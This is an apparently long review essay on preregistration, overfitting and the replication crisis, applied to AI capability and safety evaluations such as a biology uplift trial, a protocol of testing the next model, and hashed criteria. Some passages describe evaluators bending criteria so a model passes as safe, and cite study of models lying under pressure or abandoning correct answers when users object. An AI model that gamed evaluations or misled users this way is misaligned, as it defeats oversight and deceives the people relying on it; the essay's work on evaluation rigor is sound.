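Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Real data contain errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly has probably fitted the errors as well and will do worse on new data. They build on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit to the old:

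estimated accuracy = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of parameters that the researcher can adjust. A model with two adjustable parameters and a log probability of −20 scores −22. A model with seven fits better, at −17, but scores −24. The simpler model should predict better, and nobody needs to know when either researcher saw the data.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. If a reader can calculate both theories' scores, or if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, knowing how they arrived at their theories gives no further evidence. If the reader doesn't know what the theories are or how the two built them, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober take no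 position on which situation is more common in science.

Scoring rules can overfit too. An evaluator who reads 50 transcripts and then writes a rule with a dozen exceptions can make it agree with their own verdict on every one, but the rule may misjudge the next 50. Each exception works like an adjustable parameter. Writing the rule before reading any transcripts would prevent this, but so would testing it on transcripts that the evaluator had not used to write it. Hitchcock and Sober therefore give a reason to be suspicious of criteria written late, but fresh data can remove that reason.

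### Showing others how hard the test was

Lakens (2019), in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, makes a more modest claim than the three-premise argument. Lakens accepts that preregistration does not automatically make a test more severe, since a researcher can register a test that almost any result would pass. The purpose of preregistration, Lakens argues, is to let other people judge how severe the test was. For example, if a researcher registers three tests and reports only the significant one, anyone who reads the plan can see that the risk of a false positive was higher than the usual 5%.

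Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, replies that readers can get what they need in other ways. A preregistration shows how the final analysis differs from the original plan, but Rubin thinks readers should care more about how the final analysis compares with all the other reasonable analyses, planned or not. If researchers explain their choices, publish their data and materials, and show how the results change under different assumptions, the original plan is mainly of historical interest. A researcher who registers one test and then switches to another should give readers a good reason for the test they used, and that reason can be convincing even if nobody knows about the switch.

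Rubin also distinguishes harmful omissions from harmless ones. A woman who uses one urine sample for a pregnancy test and a drug test, and reports only that she is pregnant, has not misled anyone about the pregnancy. She would mislead people if she took 100 pregnancy tests and reported only the one positive result. Open data would reveal the other 99. Rubin accepts that the woman could delete them, but points out that this would be fraud, which preregistration does not reliably prevent either.

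Some of the evidence on forking paths supports Rubin. Only a handful of Cassee and Feldt's thousands of reruns reproduced the original software study's results. Even if the original researchers had registered one of those analyses and reported it honestly, readers would not have known how unusual the result was. But Rubin relies on readers to notice poor reasoning, and reviewers mostly failed to notice it in the work of Miao and colleagues' agents. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also often can't publish their data. And a tester who tries six prompts and saves only the last has not committed fraud, but readers have no record of the other five.

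The disagreement is partly about what severity means. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (Rubin, 2024) contrasts Mayo's account with that of Karl Popper, whose work supporters of preregistration often cite. Popper measured severity by how much more probable a hypothesis makes the evidence than background knowledge alone does. A researcher's hidden searches do not affect this measure, and Popper trusted rival scientists to expose weak theories through public criticism. Preregistration therefore helps readers judge severity in Mayo's sense but not in Popper's. When a company tests its own unreleased model, few rivals can criticise the work, which is a reason to prefer Mayo's sense in that case.

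Rubin also argues that preregistration fails even on Mayo's account if researchers may depart from the plan for good reasons. Researchers can't list every departure they would have made with other data, so nobody can calculate the error rate. This seems right about the exact rate, but it is a less convincing reason to treat such a study like one with no plan, because a reader who has the plan can see what changed and ask for the original analysis as well.

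### Reasons written above the bottom line

Yudkowsky (2007) makes a related argument about reasoning in general in *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp hint at which one. A clever arguer sells their services to the higher bidder, the owner of box B. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first, and only then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

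Different signs would have changed the number the inquirer wrote but not the sentence the arguer wrote, so the arguer's sentence is evidence of who paid more and provides little evidence about the diamond. Nothing the arguer adds above it can change that. Yudkowsky applies this to a driver who doesn't want to pay for new brakes and looks for reasons why the squealing might be harmless. The driver's safety depends on what made them decide against the repair, however good the reasons they find later.

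This argument applies to fixing a conclusion early, not to fixing a criterion early. If a team registers "below 60% means the skill is absent" before seeing the evidence, its conclusion still depends on the score. A team that decides to release the model and then looks for a cutoff above the model's score has, like the arguer, fixed its conclusion first.

Yudkowsky is right about the sentence at the bottom of the page, but the reasons above it can still be evidence for a reader. If box B really has a blue stamp, that is evidence no matter who mentions it, though the reader has to allow for the signs that the arguer left out. The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that false claims are usually harder to argue for. If a clever arguer could make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, hearing a convincing case should raise a reader's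 confidence in a claim from 50% to 60%.

Yudkowsky's claim that later arguments change nothing also depends on the conclusion being final. One reader of the essay commented that people often start with a tentative conclusion and then partly correct it. If an evaluator drafts "no cause for concern", searches for a justification and gives up because none survives inspection, the evaluator has learned something from the search. Yudkowsky intended the essay as a caution about one's own thinking. He warned against using it to dismiss other people's arguments, writing that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the Sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

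### Two evaluators with the same criterion

Suppose two evaluators, Ruth and Paul, independently assess the model from the previous section's example, which completes 9 of 50 tasks and refuses 10. A month earlier, Ruth registered the criterion that the model passes as safe if it completes fewer than 20% of the tasks, counting refusals as failures. Paul proposes the same criterion after reading the outputs. The model passes with 18%, but would have failed with 22.5% if they had excluded refusals.

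Choi discusses a similar puzzle that Alan Musgrave posed in 1974, about two scientists who reach the same theory by different routes. If timing mattered in itself, the outputs would be evidence of safety when Ruth cites them but not when Paul does. A reader who knows both histories can't accept that, because Ruth and Paul cite the same outputs from the same model.

That reader should judge the result as if Ruth had reported it alone. Paul may have counted refusals as failures because the model would not have passed otherwise, but Ruth made the same choice when she had no result to protect. The reader can also calculate how often her rule would pass a dangerous model by luck, and that figure doesn't change because Paul chose the same rule late.

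A reader who had only Paul's report would have to ask which other rules he would have accepted. Until Paul gave a good reason for counting refusals as failures, the reader would have as much reason to accept 22.5% as 18%.

Ruth registered her criterion early, but that does not show it is a good one. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, as removing its safeguards would show. If the aim is to measure ability, counting refusals as failures is a mistake, even when the criterion is registered in advance. Ruth and Paul deserve equal criticism for this.

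The histories do give the reader a reason to treat Ruth and Paul differently next time. If the model had completed 11 tasks, Ruth would have had to report a failure, but nobody knows what Paul would have done.

Ruth's advantage also depends on how her report reached the reader. Suppose five evaluators had each registered a different criterion, and the company quoted Ruth's because it was the one the model passed. Although all five committed in advance, the company chose which report to quote after seeing the results, so a dangerous model would have had five chances to pass.

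## What the replication crisis shows about preregistration

A company that quotes only the evaluation its model passed is reporting selectively, as scientific journals did for decades. Journals preferred positive results, which support the researcher's hypothesis, and readers seldom saw the others. In the 2010s psychologists began systematically repeating published experiments and could not reproduce many of the results. Reformers responded to this replication crisis by promoting preregistration, among other remedies. Enough researchers have since registered their plans for others to check whether preregistration helps.

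### How many findings hold up

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the best-known attempt to measure the problem. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Before collecting data, each team chose one key result to test, showed its plan to the original researchers and registered the plan publicly. The original researchers had reported a positive result in 97 of the studies, and the new teams found a significant effect in the same direction in 35 of those. Their samples were large enough that about 89 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and as large as reported. The average effect fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20.

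In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 replications succeeded, compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology. The sample wasn't random, because teams chose which studies to repeat and tended to skip those that needed monkeys or brain scanners. A replication can also fail even if the original finding was true, for instance because the new participants differed in a way nobody thought important.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education, political science, sociology and business. By the usual criterion, a significant result that matches the original pattern, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% if each paper counts once. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

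The answer depended heavily on that criterion. Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other definitions of a successful replication and reported the results for all 13, with success rates for papers ranging from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate came from testing whether the original effect lay within the replication's confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the new data. The highest came from combining the old and new evidence, which counts the original result towards its own confirmation. Anyone who wanted to defend or attack the social sciences could have chosen a suitable definition after seeing the results.

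*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a replication rate low without a target for what is acceptable, which is a fair objection to the word "low". Some decline is also normal when researchers repeat only positive results, because those are more likely to include lucky overestimates. But Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the claims in these papers were significant, and only about half of those they repeated held up. Luck, selective publication or flexible analysis must have added some of the positive results.

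These projects can't show how much preregistration would have helped. The replication teams had a fixed plan, but they also had fresh data and a guarantee that their results would be reported. A fluke would probably have disappeared in new data even without a plan. To better isolate the plan's effect, researchers have compared studies from before and after registration became compulsory, or registered and unregistered studies.

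### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure a trial is designed to test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two did. Before publication, investigators had registered all 25 later trials, but none of the earlier 30, on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov, which meant declaring each trial's primary outcome.

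Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original primary outcome. That range is close to the 57% of the earlier period, and this similarity is the best reason in the paper to think that registration mattered.

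However, registration and date coincide exactly in these trials, so comparing the trials can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later drugs weren't tested against stronger treatments. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely if it had any effect. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't establish a cause.

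Deaths are a further check, because an investigator can't easily redefine them. Treatments reduced deaths from all causes in 5 of the 24 early trials that reported them, but in at most 1 of the 25 later ones. If switching outcomes were the whole explanation, that share should have stayed about the same. The counts are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the later treatments also being less effective.

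Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, cite two studies of registration requirements. Oostrom found that the requirements made drug trials less likely to favour their sponsors. Fang and Humphreys, in an unpublished study, compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals required registration, and found no sign that the requirement changed how the p-values were distributed near the cut-off for significance.

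### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration

In psychology, the largest contrast comes from registered reports, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they could find up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

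A gap of 52 percentage points is hard to dismiss, but journals could have created all of it by rejecting dull results. Suppose 44% of studies support their first hypothesis, whether or not anyone registers them, and that ordinary journals publish every positive study and a fraction x of the rest. The share of positive results in print is then

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56x)

which comes to 96% when x is about 1/30. A journal that printed only one negative study in 30 would produce the observed gap even if no researcher ever bent an analysis. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both, and their comparison can't divide the credit.

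Researchers may also bring different hypotheses to the two formats. With a registered report, the journal will publish the study even if it finds no effect, and that guarantee matters more to someone who doubts a famous effect than to someone confident of a striking result. In 2023, O'Mahony's *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* still found relatively little evidence on whether the format was reducing bias as intended.

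Ordinary preregistration leaves journals free to reject a dull result, so it better shows the effect of the plan alone. Psychologists who matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics found almost no difference in the share of positive results, which averaged 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were a little smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Preregistration had clearer benefits for planning. The median sample was 216 participants in the preregistered studies and 116 in the unregistered ones, and researchers who preregistered were more than twice as likely to have calculated how many participants they needed.

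Although the studies were matched, the psychologists counted results differently in the two groups. In the preregistered studies, they counted results for hypotheses in the plan. The unregistered studies had no plan, so the psychologists counted nearly every result in the results section, including some that the original researchers may never have meant as tests. If those side results were less often positive, they would have lowered the unregistered figure and hidden a benefit of preregistration.

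### Loose plans and broken ones

Preregistration can also fail because the plan contains too little detail. Economists can study this directly because their main registry requires only a few basic facts about a trial and makes a detailed analysis plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles that reported randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before completion, and 44 of those registrations included an analysis plan.

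A result is significant at the 5% level when the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If neither researchers nor journals care about that threshold, there should be about as many results just above it as just below. An excess just above suggests that someone has changed analyses to reach the threshold or discarded results that fell short. Brodeur and colleagues found that results near the threshold were only 2 percentage points less likely to be significant in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference chance could easily explain. Among registered trials, results near the threshold were about 10 points less likely to be significant if the trial had a pre-analysis plan.

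They also estimated how strongly journals favoured significant results, by calculating how many times likelier a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one:

| Trials | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 times |
| All registered trials | 1.65 times |
| Registered with an analysis plan | 1.38 times |
| Registered without one | 2.09 times |

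The figures may partly reflect who chooses to write a plan, so they don't establish that registration works only when it comes with a detailed plan. Registered trials without a plan did worse than trials with no registration at all, and it is hard to see how filing a few basic facts could cause that. Near the 5% significance threshold, trials with a plan also did no better than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues had not registered this part of their analysis and call it exploratory. They add that the association might weaken if journals made plans compulsory, since reluctant researchers would then write them too.

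The registrations were often poor. About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention, and in eight articles none of the estimates matched a registered outcome. Some researchers registered something as broad as "health outcomes" when they could have specified the incidence of cardiac arrest. Estimates matched vague registrations more often than specific ones (74% against 68%), as one would expect, since a vague description covers more outcomes. Only 29 of the 83 trials were registered before they began.

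Psychologists, unlike economists, have a settled custom of telling readers when they depart from a plan, but they don't reliably follow it. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Researchers had followed the plan completely in two studies. Of the other 25, they disclosed every departure in one and no departures in nine. Selective reporting is common in survey experiments too. Franco and colleagues, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, compared published articles with the original questionnaires. Researchers had left out at least one experimental condition in about 40% of the studies and at least one outcome in about 70%.

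Many of these departures may have been sensible, and some of the plans were probably bad. But a reader who sees the word "preregistered" and doesn't open the plan will assume the study followed it, when it may not have.

Even experts on preregistration have wrongly described their own analyses as preregistered. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open materials, and 86% of their replication attempts succeeded. The researchers wrote that they had preregistered all their analyses, but they had registered the individual experiments and not the analysis that supported the claim in the title. Critics who went through the project's files also argued that it had originally set out to test whether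 effects shrink as researchers repeat the experiments. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

Nosek and Nelson, who co-wrote the paper, had done as much as anyone to explain preregistration and p-hacking to other psychologists, so they knew the rules. The retraction shows how easily researchers can misremember what they committed to, and the critics could prove that this had happened only because the original plans were public and dated. It doesn't show that the 16 findings were false or that rigorous methods are useless.

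### Honest analysts reach different answers

Results can also vary widely when analysts have no stake in the outcome. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to show a red card to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. Estimates of the odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than for lighter-skinned players to almost three times as high. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior expectations explained much of the variation.

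That dataset could have been unusually ambiguous, so Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many co-authors (2026) repeated the exercise on 100 published studies in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each study and gave the original data to at least five analysts. Across 504 reanalyses, the analysts agreed with the published conclusion 74% of the time, found no clear effect in 24% and found the opposite effect in 2%. Only a third of their estimates came within a narrow margin of the original.

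All the analysts supported the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. For each of the other 66, someone who disliked the published conclusion could have asked a handful of competent analysts and found at least one who did not confirm it. Conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational data, which usually require analysts to make more choices. Aczel and colleagues point out that their analysts had seen the original papers. Some may have copied the published approach, and others may have wanted to find something new, so the true amount of disagreement could be higher or lower than the study found.

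The reanalysed effects were also smaller on average than the originals, which could mean that the original researchers had favoured analyses that gave large effects. There was little sign of this in economics and political science. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) varied the analyses and found that the median effect was 99% of the published size. Many individual results were fragile there too, with 72% of significant estimates staying significant and in the same direction.

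Preregistration can't remove this kind of disagreement. If all 29 teams that analysed the football data had registered their analyses first, they could still have produced 29 different estimates, though no one could have suspected a team of choosing its analysis to get a particular answer. Leek, in *The analyst is a random variable*, argues that the stated uncertainty of a result should include how much it would have varied with another analyst. He says this is difficult to estimate because most datasets are analysed by only one person or team.

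### Criteria bent to suit a candidate

In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers either chose to register or had to do so along with everyone else in their field, so registered and unregistered studies may differ in many other ways. Uhlmann and Cohen's 2005 hiring experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters decided which participants would commit to their criteria in advance. The experimenters also measured directly how participants bent their criteria, instead of inferring it from a pattern of published results.

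Some of their participants judged a man and a woman applying to be chief of police. One applicant was streetwise and the other had more formal education, and the experimenters varied which was the man. Participants recognised each applicant's actual strengths, but decided that the job called for whichever strengths the man had. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, they adjusted the requirements to favour the woman instead. The discrimination disappeared only in the last experiment, among participants who had to rate each qualification's importance before judging the applicants.

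An evaluator could do the same with a model's test results without misreporting any scores. A model might do well on written questions about laboratory work and badly on planning an experiment. An evaluator who hopes to release the model could decide, after seeing the scores, that planning matters more. Asking the evaluator to weight the two tests before seeing either score would prevent this.

Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments need extra scrutiny because they fit the case for early commitment so neatly. They appeared in *Psychological Science*. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 24 social psychology results from that journal's 2008 issues, 7 replicated. Uhlmann and Cohen's paper was published three years before that sample, but it comes from the same field and period, before most psychologists had heard of preregistration. Until other researchers have repeated the commitment experiment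 with large samples and a registered plan, it is better evidence that criteria can shift in this way than that committing early reliably prevents it.

### When the lessons carry over to AI tests

How much of this applies to a test of an AI system depends partly on how many choices the tester has. If a test has published questions, fixed prompts and an answer key, the tester can change little except the pass mark. Judging whether a model could help run a cyberattack involves far more choices, which makes a plan more useful but also harder to write. A developer who registers only an intention to "test cyber capabilities" has committed to very little, as has an economist who registers "health outcomes" without saying which ones.

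Heart researchers hoped to find benefits, and they reported them less often once they had to name their outcomes in advance. AI developers usually hope to find no danger, so if registration affects them the same way, they should report alarming results more often. If alarming results stay as rare as before, either developers weren't bending their criteria or the registrations were too loose to stop them.

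It is also easier for a developer to find reassurance than for a psychologist to make a discovery. When Aczel and colleagues' analysts disagreed with a published conclusion, they were 11 times as likely to report no clear effect as to report the opposite effect. Real effects easily disappear under a different analysis, and a developer needs only "no clear effect" to write a reassuring safety report. The developer would therefore have to show that its test could have detected the danger, which a psychologist who reports a positive result doesn't have to do.

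Medical researchers began registering trials partly because many major journals made it a condition of publication, and a researcher who refused had nowhere good to publish. A company that tests its own AI model can publish the report on its own website, so pressure to preregister has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator, a customer or a government institute with early access to the model. They would also have to insist on seeing unwelcome results, because a developer can register an excellent plan and then never report what the test found.

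Someone also has to compare the plan with the report. The economists' registry doesn't vet the plans that researchers upload, and Brodeur, Cook and colleagues had to read 83 registrations by hand to find out how many estimates matched the plans. For an AI test, whoever makes the comparison would also need the log of every run. A field trial in economics can last for months, and the registry lists its start and end dates, so anyone can see that researchers registered 54 of the 83 trials after the trials had begun. An AI evaluation may take only an afternoon, so unless someone other than the developer holds the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the developer registered the plan before or after running the evaluation.

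## Preregistered tests of what AI models can do

Outsiders can more easily tell when a plan was written if the test involves people, because recruiting them takes months and leaves records. In 2025 a research group called Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, to find out whether AI models help beginners do practical biology. The models already did very well on written questions. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives an example in an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew how much this ability would help a novice in a laboratory.

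### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomized trial with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked alone, using a virus that doesn't cause disease, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

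Before the participants started, the researchers registered a primary endpoint, the single outcome by which they would judge the trial. To meet it, a participant had to complete all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Each task had a numerical pass mark, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The statistician randomly assigned participants to groups using numbers from an American government agency's public random number stream, taken at times registered in advance, so nobody could keep redrawing the groups to get a split they preferred.

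Four of the 77 people with AI reached the endpoint (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The registered one-sided test of whether the AI group did better was not significant (p = 0.759).

Hong and colleagues registered the detailed statistical plan while the trial was running and lowered the pass mark for virus production after it had ended. They did both before they learned who had been in which group.

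### Counting everyone or only those who stayed

AI came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture, and whether that benefit was statistically significant depended on whom the researchers counted.

| Participants counted | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| The 128 who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

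The 25 people who attended less often were split almost evenly between the groups, and only two in each group had succeeded. Leaving them out raised both success rates and widened the gap from 13.5 to 17.2 percentage points, which brought the p-value below 0.05.

It is reasonable to count either all participants or only those who stayed. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but not after some people leave, since those who found the AI useless may have quit sooner. But someone determined to make a weapon would presumably not skip sessions, so the people who stayed may be a better guide to the danger. Hong and colleagues had chosen the count of all participants as their main analysis, so the result to quote is 0.059.

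They also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, because they regarded each task as a separate skill. Dividing the usual 5% risk of a false positive among the four tests would give a cut-off of 0.0125, which neither figure for cell culture would meet. But they write in their discussion that access to models "did improve" performance on this task. This claim goes further than their main analysis supports, although a 13.5-point gap does not suggest that AI made no difference.

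### An endpoint that almost nobody reached

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had 90% power. Only nine people completed the tasks. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

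This was partly because of the endpoint, which counted someone who completed two core tasks and narrowly missed the third the same as someone who completed none. The researchers had expected AI to help most with cloning, raising the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%. Cloning was far harder than they expected, and it was the only task that fewer people finished with AI than without it, though the difference was small. The models often gave wrong answers about the materials cloning required.

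The result is more reassuring in percentage points than as a ratio. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out the ratio of 2.15 that the researchers had planned for. In percentage points, a rough calculation puts the difference somewhere between 9 points worse with AI and 6 points better, far short of the 21.6-point improvement they had planned for. A company that had promised to act on an improvement of 30 points could therefore treat the trial as a clear negative, but the trial would be of little use to one that had promised to act on a doubling.

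Once they saw how few people were finishing, Hong and colleagues could have made cell culture the main outcome. Keeping the registered endpoint prevented that, but it left the trial with a weak answer to its main question. They could have partly avoided this by registering a fallback, such as switching the main outcome to the number of steps completed if fewer than 10% of all participants finished. The overall completion rate doesn't show which group is ahead, so someone could have checked it halfway through without biasing the comparison. Hong and colleagues themselves recommend larger pilot studies or longer trials.

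### The pooled estimate

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

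Hong and colleagues label this analysis post hoc. They fitted four versions of the model and chose one by how well each predicted held-out data. All four gave similar pooled estimates, so the choice mattered little. They probably would not have pooled the tasks if the primary endpoint had favoured AI. The pooled estimate is still the better guide to the size of the effect, because it uses far more of the data than a comparison of nine successes, but it can't serve as a registered test of whether there is an effect.

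They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and more people reached 21 of them with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so one group's early lead can carry through the later steps.

### New models and registered forecasts

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to Righetti. Participants in the AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the last session was on 22 August. The trial therefore tested a changing set of models, and participants had the newest ones only briefly. The results appeared six months later, in February 2026.

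Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial each time. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quick written tests companies use in between still predict what people can do. This assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial goes badly, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model itself. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building some well-known sets of biology questions. Righetti sees the need for skilled staff as a greater obstacle than the money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year.

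Righetti also argues for registering forecasts, which provided a useful comparison here. In a separate survey, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The result surprised most of them, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk. Without written predictions, hindsight bias might have made the result seem less surprising.

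The forecasters' mistakes are also easier to tell apart because they gave a number for each group. They overestimated how much AI would help, but they also expected nearly twice as many people to succeed without it as actually did. Part of the surprise therefore came from underestimating how hard the work is for beginners, and that difficulty may change more slowly than the models do.

### Testing a model that is already public

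Active Site's researchers could not have known their results in advance, but anyone can test a public model privately before registering a plan. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the test for the next eligible model to be released. To measure how well this works, they took each set-up that had produced a false result on one model and checked whether it did so again on the next:

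mitigation rate = #{(m, c) : H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c) : H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}

Here m is a model, c is a set-up, and H is 1 if the set-up produces the false result on that model and 0 if it doesn't. The next model is the first later release that gives usable answers with that set-up. The rates are 73.9% for the peer reviews (17 of 23 cases) and 72.7% for the food diaries (32 of 44).

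They registered a test of the method itself on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks failed on it.

Luck probably accounts for much of the diary result. With 100 diaries, a model that tossed a coin would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, so a set-up that had succeeded by luck would fail on the next model about 69% of the time. The observed failure rate, 72.7%, is close to that. Only two results reached 59%, the level that would normally count as statistically significant, and neither set-up reached it again on the next model. The protocol is no less useful for this, since it should filter out lucky results. But the experiment is weaker evidence about whether a prompt carefully built to mislead one model would also mislead its successor.

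A researcher could try to get around the protocol by registering the set-up that had worked best on the latest model, or most often on earlier ones. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of these attempts. If the researcher allowed only models from one company, it blocked at least half, though some of those comparisons had very few cases. When Thomas and colleagues altered the diary data to contain a real effect, the next model confirmed it about as often as a repeat test on the same model did.

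Waiting for a new model without first committing to a set-up offers much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one of the 11 set-ups, so a researcher free to try them all could have found one. Researchers could also register many set-ups in private and reveal only the one that worked. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-identical plans or by publishing every plan after a set period. The wait for the next eligible model is short, with a median of about ten days.

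Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for research that uses models to label data, and tested it on two yes-or-no questions. It only partly suits tests of dangerous abilities. A developer could use its current model to choose the tasks and pass mark, register them, and then test its next model. However, the developer has access to the next model for weeks or months before the public does, so a registration dated before the release doesn't show that the developer committed before it could test the model. And if a government needs to know what a particular public model can do, it can't find out by testing that model's successor.

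### What a hash proves

Several researchers in 2026 used hashes to show that they had not altered their criteria. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked three models to work out the laws of worlds that don't follow modern physics, such as one in which force is proportional to speed. Before collecting the data, Zhang put the prompts, predictions, pass marks and scoring programs for each world into one file that carries its own hash. Software recalculates the hash at every update and rejects the update if the two hashes differ. If Zhang finds a mistake in the criteria, a corrected version gets a new hash and the old one stays on record.

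The number of passes depended on how a pass was defined. In the world where force is proportional to speed, the models passed 6 of 15 trials. A pass required correct predictions and a correct, well-organised set of rules. If only correctness had counted, they would have passed 9.

Zhang writes that the system makes quiet changes to the criteria impossible, but this holds only for accidental edits and for changes by people who don't control the files. The owner can edit a file, replace its hash with a new one, and set the dates in the file history by hand. An outsider would notice only by comparing the result with an earlier copy. Sending the hash to a public registry would establish the date, but it wouldn't show whether the author had already run the test or how many other versions exist.

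Blandfort and Pawar (2026) also kept their plan for *Strangers to Themselves* in their own repository. They studied whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would lie under pressure or give up a correct answer when a user objects. They used part of their data to settle the methods. Before scoring the rest, they wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, with numerical limits and the wording they would use if each one failed. Nine outcomes held exactly as written, one held in part and three failed.

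Some of the nine were easy to meet. Blandfort and Pawar expected the correlation between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour to be no higher than 0.17, and it was 0.03. The failures are better evidence that preregistration was worth the effort. One method predicted a model's behaviour by running the model on newly written practice scenarios. In the first part of the data, letting the scenario writer see the real test questions improved the correlation by 0.22. In the second part, the change was −0.01. If they had published after the first part, they would have reported a sizeable effect that did not replicate.

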